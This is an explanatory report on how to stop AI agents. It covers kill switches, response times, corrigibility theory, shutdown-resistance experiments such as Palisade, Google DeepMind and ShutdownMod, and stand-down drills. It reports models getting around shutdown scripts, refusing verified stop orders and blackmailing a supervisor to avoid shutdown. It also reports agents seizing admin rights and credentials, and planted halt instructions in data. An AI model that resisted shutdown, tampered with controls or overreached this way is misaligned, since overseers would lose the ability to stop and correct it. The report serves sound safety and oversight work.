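Under the companion report's principle of interruptibility, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the means of doing so. Bengio and colleagues ask developers to make shutdown and override privileges of the surrounding system, outside the agent's reasoning. The NCSC says that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. It advises that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that controls should also restrict network access quickly and interrupt the agent's communication with its model.

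The argument for an outside mechanism is that the model may be unable or unwilling to act on a request to stop. It may have misread its task, be following an attacker's hidden instruction, or treat the stop as an obstacle to its goal. The bank refuses a cancelled key in all three cases, so the operator does not have to work out which one applies before acting.

However, an agent may be able to tamper with a stop mechanism even if the mechanism operates outside the agent's reasoning. ICAEW says that the kind of kill switch it describes cannot be ignored or overridden, but this claim is too strong for an agent that can break into the systems around it. On 19 July OpenAI's agents gained full administrator rights over a cluster of machines and obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. With that access, an agent might have been able to disable a stop mechanism that ran on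 the same machines.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises organisations to separate the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model where they can. In a case study cited by Bengio and colleagues, Singapore's AI regulator similarly recommends putting the kill switch on a separate control system that the agent cannot alter. For the invoice agent, the bank's administration page would be such a system, provided the agent has no login for it.

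#### Graduated intervention

Not every irregularity warrants full termination, so Bengio and colleagues want developers to provide a range of measures, from throttling and pausing through isolation to termination. Deployers then decide which measure suits each level of risk. Bengio and colleagues cite IBM's "containment ladder", which starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. The wholesaler might hold all payments if one invoice looks wrong, and revoke the bank credential if the agent pays the same invoice twice.

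Graduated intervention protects useful work, but it can give a harmful agent more time. An agent that is breaking into other systems could copy credentials or set up another route while it is being throttled. Operators should therefore be able to go straight to a full stop, which should probably be the first response to an agent with strong hacking skills.

Both documents are based on expert judgement and companies' existing practices, not on experiments showing that these designs reduce harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence behind their ten principles varies considerably. The NCSC expects effective practices to change, and its formal guidance will eventually replace the August advice.

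### How much time people have

The NCSC distinguishes agents whose actions a person approves in advance from agents that a person monitors and can interrupt. Monitoring protects only if the person can act before the damage is done. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the agency had already told organisations to decide, before deployment, who can stop an agent. The August advice adds that organisations may want to run early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to intervene. The UK government has since warned that serious incidents with agents could unfold too fast for existing emergency arrangements to handle, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*.

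OpenAI described its own time limits in August. Its monitors examine models' written reasoning and tool use, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under these limits, up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause.

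The rule's main benefit is that it changes what happens when staff are unsure. If it had covered the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's responders would have had to pause the run they let continue, because the alert was plainly not false. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the first alert would have come at 12:33. OpenAI says the agents read its 956 stored secrets at 14:43, so a timely pause could have prevented this.

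A group of agents can still do a lot in 30 minutes. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting confidential data from its systems. Even if an alert had gone out promptly, pausing the agents at the 30-minute deadline would have been too late to stop other agents from seeing the credentials.

In a hypothetical example, 700 agents each take one action a minute, which comes to 21,000 actions in 30 minutes. If notifying staff takes another 30 minutes, the total is 42,000.

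Seven hundred agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but the hypothetical's rate of one action a minute is invented. The daily totals in Hugging Face's report add up to 17,613 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Dubach, which is fewer than 100 per half hour on average. The agents did more than this, because the total omits actions that Hugging Face could not recover and anything the agents did elsewhere. The hypothetical shows how quickly actions could accumulate, but it cannot predict damage, because a single successful command that exposes a company's credentials can do more harm than thousands of failed login attempts.

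### Automatic shutdown and false alarms

The Next Web reports that OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that it was building automated shutdown. Its stated goal is a system of graded responses, up to fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. OpenAI's technical report describes a more limited step, in which a test ends automatically if paged staff do not respond within a short time. This would help when an engineer is asleep or misses the message, but people would still make the decision whenever they answer.

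Fully automatic shutdown would save the time people spend investigating, but it would also act on every false alarm. How much this matters depends on how often the monitor is wrong, and there appears to be no public error rate for this kind of monitor. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show what an operator would need to know.

Suppose a false stop costs the wholesaler $500 in staff time. A real fault costs $20,000 if it runs for 30 minutes before a person intervenes, and an automatic pause would prevent that loss. Forty false stops cost as much as one real fault, so the automatic pause is worthwhile if at least one alarm in 41 is real.

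Now suppose the monitor checks 100,000 batches of invoices, of which ten are going wrong, and catches all ten. The result depends heavily on how many harmless batches it flags:

| Harmless batches wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Is an automatic pause worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 100 | About 1 in 11 | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 101 | No |

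In the second case, the wholesaler would do better to have a person check each alarm first. The monitor correctly passes 99% of harmless batches, but real faults are so rare that false alarms still far outnumber real ones.

The harm from a false stop also varies between settings. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of Forescout, which sells security products, warns that the wrong defensive action in medical and industrial systems can be as disruptive as an attack. A hospital, for example, may have to postpone operations if a false alarm stops the agent that schedules them.

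In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders should estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the least risky first, which often means advising a person rather than changing the system. He was discussing cyber defence in general, but the same approach suits agents. Software could automatically hold the invoice agent's outgoing payments, since a person can release them an hour later with little harm. A person would decide whether to revoke the agent's credentials or end its work altogether.

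Fully automatic shutdown is easiest to justify in tests like ExploitGym, where a false alarm wastes some computing time and delays a result, while a missed alarm may let agents into another company's systems. It is harder to justify for agents that run essential services, unless the organisation has staff or simpler software ready to take over. An attacker might also set off false alarms on purpose to shut down a service without breaking into it, for example by planting text that makes a harmless agent look dangerous.

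## Do AI agents stop when they are told to?

AI agents usually stop when told to, but no model in the largest recent study stopped every time. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) told agents to stop in 63,000 tests based on software tasks. The agents stopped in about 97% of tests on two sets of tasks and about 90% on a third. These tests cover only shutdown by instruction, which works only if the model complies.

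### Why an agent might resist

Suppose an agent's goal is to pay a batch of invoices. If someone stops it halfway, half the invoices stay unpaid, which is worse by the standard of that goal. An agent that can influence whether people stop it therefore has a reason to prevent them, even if it doesn't fear being switched off or value its own existence. To remove that reason, its designers have to make stopping as acceptable to the agent as carrying on.

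*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses a simple model to show that getting an AI agent to stop when told to is harder than it sounds. The paper defines a "corrigible" agent as one that tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and remains correctable as it modifies itself or creates other agents. In the model, the agent acts, its programmers either press a stop button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers try to make stopping acceptable to the agent by rewarding it for shutting down after they press the button.

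These numbers are invented. The invoice agent scores one point for each of 100 invoices, and there is a 50% chance that the clerk will press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by misleading the clerk, or raise it to 90% by misbehaving on purpose. Either action takes five points off its score if the work continues. The table gives the agent's expected score for each choice.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Provoke the press |
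|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 75 | **90.5** | 54.5 |
| 100 points | **100** | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 150 points | 125 | 100.5 | **144.5** |

The agent does best by keeping the clerk away from the button if the reward is too low, and by alarming the clerk into pressing it if the reward is too high. In this example, the agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between about 89 and 101 points. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise in general for an agent that maximises its expected score and can give up some score to change the chance of a press. They also assumed that programmers can define a safe shutdown, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

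If an agent's reward for shutting down exactly matches the value of its unfinished work, it is indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. But it then has no reason to keep the button working. According to Soares and colleagues, penalties for tampering don't solve the problem either, because the agent still gains from tampering in ways the penalties don't cover. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. They were mainly concerned with future systems that could outwit their programmers, and noted that simpler agents are easy to stop.

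An agent can also learn during training to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, studies this problem. According to MIRI's (2016) summary, a common learning method, Q-learning, already avoids the problem because it values each action by the best action that could follow. Another method, Sarsa, needs modification because it values an action by what the agent actually does next, including any interruption. These proofs apply to agents that learn from rewards in particular ways, so they don't cover a language model that has never been interrupted but can infer from its instructions that stopping would leave the task unfinished.

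#### Thornley's theorems and an objection

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its work competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often manipulate the button, even when they must give up something else they value. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, agents that care more about the distant future will give up more to do so.

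Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six assumptions behind the first theorem. In simplified form, they are:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better result.
- Moving probability between results that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
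- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
- It does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

An agent like this will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects a better result from staying on, and cause the button to be pressed if it expects a better result from shutting down.

Thorstad questions the last assumption with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that gives weight to people's wishes would likewise care whether it had obeyed a request. The request also gives the agent information. If the clerk orders the invoice agent to stop, the agent has probably missed a problem, so carrying on may no longer be the best way to achieve its own goal.

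This objection is strong against the claim that almost any capable agent will resist, but it depends on the agent interpreting the request correctly. The agent may also have information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an assistant and a person who each know something the other does not. Even in idealised cases, giving either of them more information can make the assistant more or less willing to wait for the person's decision. Better records would therefore not necessarily make the invoice agent easier to stop.

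Thorstad mainly criticizes the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would require an agent to keep going after urgent warnings. A wholesaler can lose money from a much milder failure, such as an agent finishing the current batch before it stops.

#### Agents designed to accept shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down. If the agent escaped its controls and reached its own off-button, it would press the button and do no further harm. The worry is that the agent would do best by provoking people into stopping it, as in the third row of the table above. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it looks.

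Another approach trains agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026) in which agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. The trained agents collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had, and were about equally likely to choose a short or a long game. Thorstad objects that this indifference leaves useful work undone. In his example, a conventional agent usually extends the game from two moves to five and collects both coins, while a fully indifferent one does so only half the time. Most businesses would not want an invoice agent that was as likely to quit early as to keep working. The games were also much simpler than the work commercial agents do.

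### Palisade's experiments

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, provided the best-known early evidence of resistance to shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which required getting around the script. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

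When the researchers added an instruction to accept the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar, later test of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its stricter measure counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first or tried to submit its answers early.

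| What the model had been told about shutdown | Grok 4: resisted (Palisade) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: did not comply at once (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 88–95% | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% | 16% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | 67% | – |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 2% | 0% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, but the wording made a very large difference in both. Google DeepMind concluded that the original test had given the models conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible. Its most effective wording also explained how to comply, because Gemini sometimes interpreted a shutdown as requiring it to stop responding altogether, and did so. The model still complied in all 1,000 runs when the researchers told it they would wipe it and replace it with a newer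 one. It also complied every time when the shutdown order came after it had finished the problems. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini gave the same results over 500 runs each.

These results are good evidence against a strong survival drive, which Palisade's researchers had not claimed to find. Their paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, also attributes much of the behaviour to a tendency to complete tasks. The remaining dispute is over what that tendency means. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that a model which avoids shutdown to finish its task is following exactly the reasoning that theorists predicted, and that developers cannot write an explicit instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that a model may avoid a particular shutdown because it would interrupt a task, without having any general tendency to preserve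 itself.

Both positions fit the data, and the practical result for an operator is similar. An invoice agent that misunderstands its priorities will keep making payments after being told to stop, just as one with a survival drive would. The difference matters when fixing the agent, because clearer instructions can correct a misunderstanding but might only hide a deeper motive.

Thorstad adds reasons for caution about Palisade's results. The experiments used a single harmless task, the resistance that remained under clear instructions came largely from one of 13 models, and further clarification might have removed it. The models are also old by late-2026 standards.

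Other experiments tested whether a model would try to prevent a shutdown before anyone ordered one. In a 2025 Anthropic test described by Thorstad, Claude 4 could read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve one another, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty in their training data, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If such behaviour occurs outside experiments, asking one agent to shut down another would be risky.

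### How ShutdownMod works

Biyani and colleagues wanted a test that they could apply to ordinary work. Their method, ShutdownMod, takes a record of an agent doing a task, cuts it off at some point, adds a request to stop and asks a model to respond as if it were the agent. They used 50 records from each of three sources:

- *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of bugs in real software projects for an agent to fix.
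- *Terminal-Bench 2*, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer.
- *SWE-chat*, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents.

The researchers tested seven models with six requests. One was a plain order to stop, and another was a report that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt. In the other four, the researchers told the agent that a system failure required its computing resources, that a shutdown was scheduled, that the task had been cancelled, or that it had used 95% of its budget for text. They made each request at ten points in each of 150 records, for a total of 63,000 tests (7 × 150 × 6 × 10).

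Each model could stop, postpone the stop, refuse it or check whether the request was genuine. To allow this check, a controller program outside the model signed each request with a secret cryptographic key. The agent's instructions already contained a short code identifying the trusted operator's key. If the agent asked for a check, the controller confirmed the signature and the agent then decided what to do. The signature covered the wording of the request, the task and the time, so nobody could copy an old order into a different task.

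The researchers counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed or refused the stop, or proposed more work on the task. They put replies that neither stopped nor continued the work, such as empty or garbled ones, in a separate category.

### What the agents did

The table shows the percentage of non-compliant responses when the models could check the request.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
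|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All models | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

These rates are far lower than Palisade's, but they do not show that developers have since solved the problem, because the tests differ. ShutdownMod uses newer models, gives them a direct order and tells them in advance how to respond. Palisade's original test announced a shutdown without asking the models to accept it.

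A model's average can hide weaknesses on particular kinds of request. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 27.5% of the system-failure requests on Terminal-Bench 2 but only 2.3% of the cancellations. On SWE-chat, it failed to comply with 18.2% of the plain orders to stop. Non-compliance was lowest on all three sources when the task was cancelled, perhaps because cancelling removes the reason to continue. An operator who wants the invoice agent to stop might therefore do better to tell it that the payment run is cancelled than to send a plain order. However, the requests differed in several ways, and the tests do not isolate the cause.

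The timing of the stop instruction had no consistent effect on compliance. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the record to 1.2% near the end, and more of the later responses claimed the work was almost finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, non-compliance peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. On SWE-chat, it barely changed.

#### The reasons they gave

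Another AI model sorted the non-compliant responses by their stated reason. The table shows the main categories as percentages of those responses.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
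| Accepts the order but chooses "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |

Some of these failures look like confusion over the controls. In nearly half of the non-compliant responses to plain orders on SWE-chat, the model accepted the order without requesting a delay or mentioning unfinished work, yet chose the command to postpone. In other cases a model misread the order. In one test, Kimi K3 was told that its budget was nearly used up and that it must stop, and it responded that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

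Most of the non-compliant responses on the two benchmarks proposed more work without formally refusing or postponing. A monitor that checks only for explicit refusals would miss these responses. What a model writes is also weak evidence of why it acted, as Anthropic found when it relied on its models' explanations of their break-ins.

#### Refusals after verification

Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still did not stop. Agents failed to comply with about 1.1% of the requests they had confirmed as genuine on SWE-chat, 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 0.9% on Terminal-Bench 2. There were few non-compliant responses overall, and these cases made up 60.8% of them on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.

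Doubt about the sender can't explain these refusals. In one of them, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. Models in Palisade's experiments behaved similarly, but at a much higher rate.

Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 1.8% of the Terminal-Bench 2 requests it had verified and 28.7% of those it hadn't. Verifying a request may have made the model more likely to comply, but verification was optional, and a model that was already going to ignore a request had little reason to verify it. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that verification caused the difference.

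### Genuine orders and planted ones

An agent that obeys every order to stop is easy to sabotage. For example, if a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers, a fraudster could put "emergency halt, cease all payments" in the small print of an invoice, and the suppliers would go unpaid. An agent that ignores suspicious orders avoids this, but it may also ignore a legitimate order from the wholesaler's finance manager.

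Biyani and colleagues measured both failures in runs without the signature check. On Terminal-Bench 2, Fable 5 did not comply with 23.0% of genuine requests, compared with 0.0% when it could check their signatures. The researchers also hid the emergency-halt message in data that the agents read during their tasks, such as spreadsheets and program code. The agents should have carried on in these cases, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32, while Fable 5 stopped in only one.

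The published non-compliance figures for runs without the check include every failure to stop, even empty and garbled replies, while the figures for runs with the check exclude such replies. To make the two comparable, the next table shows the percentage of all Terminal-Bench 2 responses in which the model did not stop, both with and without the check.

| Model | Did not stop, check available (%) | Did not stop, no check (%) | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
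|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 did much better with the check, though its rate fell to 6.1%, not zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse with it. The more complicated procedure may have confused the model, since in many replies it neither stopped nor continued the work. A developer should test the whole procedure with the model it plans to use rather than assume that adding a signature will help.

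The trade-off is clear at the extremes. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all genuine requests and most planted ones, while Qwen 3.8 27B ignored every planted request and almost half of the genuine ones. The other models follow this pattern less closely, and 32 cases per model are too few to rank the models precisely. For example, a model that never stopped in 32 cases could still stop about one time in ten over many more cases.

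Signing shutdown requests should let an agent obey its operator and ignore planted requests, but ShutdownMod tests only the first part. Planted requests appeared only in runs without a signature check. In the main benchmark runs, every completed check confirmed the request, so the results do not show how the models respond when a check fails.

Signatures also have practical weaknesses. Anyone who steals the signing key can issue valid orders, and OpenAI's agents stole a similar key in July. A clerk who sees the invoice agent misbehaving at night may not have the key. A sensible compromise would be for the agent to pause on any order to stop and resume only if a check shows the order was false. Attackers could still cause delays by sending false orders, but a short delay in paying invoices does much less harm than a payment run that nobody can interrupt.

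### What the tests leave out

The agents in ShutdownMod responded to recordings, and the researchers blocked the commands the agents proposed. An agent's choice to stop therefore did not prove that a running process would have ended, and a proposal to continue did no damage. Each test recorded the reaction to a single request, although a real operator could repeat or clarify an order. All the tasks involved software, so the results may not apply to an agent that handles payments or hospital appointments.

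Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent could score perfectly by persuading its operator never to send a request. Their tests would not detect the kind of blackmail seen in Anthropic's experiment. The tests also do not cover an agent with harmful goals of its own, because the only goals came from the assigned tasks.

A smaller test covered more models, using only the plain order to stop on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks without a signature check. Fifteen of 19 models failed to comply in 10% of cases or fewer, but Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed in 44% and the small Qwen 3.5 9B in 78%. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5 had no failures, so one model's result is a poor guide to how the same developer's other models will behave. Qwen 3.5 9B's result suggests that resistance does not simply increase with ability. A weak model may fail to stop because it does not understand the order or the required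 format.

#### Do models recognise the tests?

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 transcripts scored 0.92 and 0.97 before the request to stop appeared. SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it.

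Recordings of real work therefore make a more convincing test, but the request itself is still a strong clue that it is a test. The judges also tended to suspect that any transcript was a test, and gave genuine transcripts in a separate collection an average score of 0.81. Their scores show how the transcripts look to an outside reader, which may differ from what the tested models recognised.

Tests may overstate or understate how often agents would resist shutdown at work, because a model may suspect that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test might comply more readily than usual. In the Google DeepMind experiments, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. The model raised this possibility in its reasoning in 89% of the runs in which it had been told in advance to comply and did not do so at once.

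### What this means for shutdown from outside the model

These percentages do not measure how often a shutdown enforced from outside the model fails. Such a shutdown, for example cancelling a bank credential, does not depend on the model's agreement. The signature check in ShutdownMod also ran outside the model. A controller that can confirm an order is genuine could end the agent's process itself. Biyani and colleagues left the decision to the model only because they wanted to measure its response.

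Compliance still matters because a cooperative agent can finish tidily and report what it has queued. Operators can rely on compliance for routine stops if they have an outside mechanism ready to stop the agent. For emergencies, the measured rates of ignoring stop orders are too high to rely on the model alone. If 700 agents each had a 1% chance of ignoring an order, on average seven would carry on. Copies of the same model may also fail together because they share weaknesses.

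A low rate of refusal does not prove that an outside mechanism is safe either. Agents in ShutdownMod had no opportunity to disable one, whereas models in Palisade's experiments did, and some disabled it. There may also be no outside mechanism at all. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where people had an opportunity to stop an AI agent but did not, they usually lacked the technical means. The language models were working from incomplete accounts, but the results suggest that many operators need to build a way to stop their agents before they worry about whether the agents will resist it.

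## How can a developer show that its shutdown works?

A developer can rehearse a shutdown in a stand-down drill and have someone independent check the result. Homeland Security News Wire argues that organisations should not give an agent access to their systems until they are sure it will stop. Drills can reveal faults before an emergency, but a shutdown could still fail even after many successful drills.

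### A stand-down drill, step by step

Tsipursky outlines a drill for broadband networks that would suit most agents. An authorised employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, one of them queued, and withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. For the wholesaler's invoice agent, the drill might go as follows.

1. *Set up work that would continue.* The software firm connects a test copy of the agent to a dummy mailbox and a test bank account, with a credential that expires at 3 pm. The agent has 40 invented invoices to pay and a payment queued for 2:30 pm. It also asks a second agent to email a made-up supplier in the afternoon.
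2. *Do one run without a stop.* Staff let all the work finish, to confirm that the queued payment and the email go out. Otherwise, their absence in the next run would prove nothing.
3. *Withdraw permission halfway.* In the next run, the clerk revokes the credential at 1:30 pm, using the same procedure as in an emergency. She does this well before 3 pm so that nobody mistakes the credential's expiry for a successful revocation.
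4. *Try the old access.* An observer attempts a small payment with the revoked credential, and with any other key or token the two agents hold. The bank should refuse every attempt.
5. *Check other systems' records.* The bank's log shows any payments after 1:30 pm, the mail server's log shows any emails, and the host's list of processes shows whether the second agent is still running.
6. *Wait and check again.* The observer returns to the logs after 2:30 pm and the next morning, because a queued task can run hours after everything looks quiet.

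TechRadar's opinion article gives a reason to test directly whether an agent's old access still works after shutdown. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists four layers to monitor (model, harness, host and network) but omits the identities and tokens through which an agent acts on other systems. An observer who checked only those four layers could confirm that the agent's process had stopped but miss a token that still worked. The agencies do ask organisations to revoke credentials after an incident, so the gap is more in monitoring than in the response.

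Tsipursky also recommends planting a malicious instruction in a document that the agent has to read. The wholesaler could combine the two tests by adding an invoice with a note that the payment freeze is over. An agent that had only been told to stop might believe the note and resume payments, but one whose credential had been revoked could not pay anyone.

### Why agents need to be tested in groups

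Two agents that each pass a shutdown drill alone can still fail one when they run together. Suppose the invoice agent and the email agent share a task list, and both can make payments. When the clerk stops the invoice agent, the email agent may find the unfinished invoices on the list and pay them with its own credential. OpenAI's agents also passed work to one another during the July break-in.

Participants in NIST's May workshop also warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach many connected services. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they recommended containment based on what an agent has permission to do. In a group drill, staff would therefore list every account the agents can use and check each one after the stop.

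In a group drill, staff could first stop one agent and watch whether another takes over its work. They could then stop all the agents at once, and finally restart one to see whether a leftover file or message makes it resume its old task. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that under the October guidance, testers should search their environments for hidden ways agents could persist or communicate.

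Testing every combination of agents is impractical, because even ten agents can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Agents that share a credential, a storage area or a task list are the best place to start. But OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, so a developer should also run a shutdown drill on the whole group in case some agents have a connection that nobody planned.

### What the October guidance asks for

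The guidance contains ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Drills belong to the first stage, but the later stages also affect what a developer should test.

The agencies want both people and AI systems to try to defeat a control before organisations rely on it. They say organisations should use AI testers only where an action outside the task could not harm critical systems. This restriction is sensible because an agent trying to break a shutdown mechanism might succeed and then act outside its task. A hospital, for example, could have human testers attack the mechanism on its live network and an AI tester attack it on an isolated copy.

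According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, control failures, and monitor outages or tampering with a monitor. If a monitor outage triggers a shutdown, an agent gains no freedom by disabling the monitor. But monitors also break for ordinary reasons, and each outage would then interrupt useful work. A developer can test this policy by switching off the monitor during a drill and timing how long the agent keeps running.

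Some shutdowns should happen without a person. The National Law Review reports that the agencies recommend automatically ending the affected runs and pausing similar agents. They also suggest "canaries", decoys such as a fake password that no agent should use. In a drill, a tester can use the fake password while staff check whether the alarm sounds and the agent stops.

#### Restarting after an incident

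Before agents restart, the agencies want organisations to rebuild the model, harness and tools from verified copies, then confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet about a day after the company restarted its cyber tests in July.

Organisations should also check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by feeding the agent's recorded actions to a monitor. But a monitor that detects only that exact sequence of actions could miss a small variation, so testers need to try new attacks as well.

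For incidents during training, the guidance warns against a recovery that reinforces the bad behaviour or makes it harder to detect. For example, if a developer rewarded a model whenever its logs showed no problems after a stop, the model might learn to keep problems out of its logs. The organisation should also record its decision to restart and the risks it has accepted. One risk assessment can cover several runs, which saves work, but the organisation then needs to notice when a later run differs from the ones assessed.

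The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) responded in a broadly similar way after agents in its own tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. On 1 October, AISI said it could resume most of its testing and described the changes as the first phase of the work.

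In November, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), an Australian government publication, advised organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. It does not cover agents in everyday use, so a business like the wholesaler would have to adapt the advice.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials of a shutdown and none fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

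(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The approximation is slightly too high for small numbers of trials, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

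After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be zero, but the developer cannot rule out 1%. A mechanism with a 1% failure rate would still pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time.

If one trial fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 trials. The developer would then need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to support a bound of 1%. If the developer repairs the fault, it has a new mechanism and should restart the count from zero.

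A developer also needs to disclose its unsuccessful attempts, because publishing only a clean batch of trials would be misleading. Suppose the shutdown mechanism fails 1% of the time and the developer keeps running batches of 300 trials until one has no failures. The developer has about an even chance of getting such a batch within 14 attempts, even if it never improves the mechanism.

#### Repeating the same task

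The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the shutdown. Repeated trials of one task are not independent, because they share whatever makes that task easy or hard to stop.

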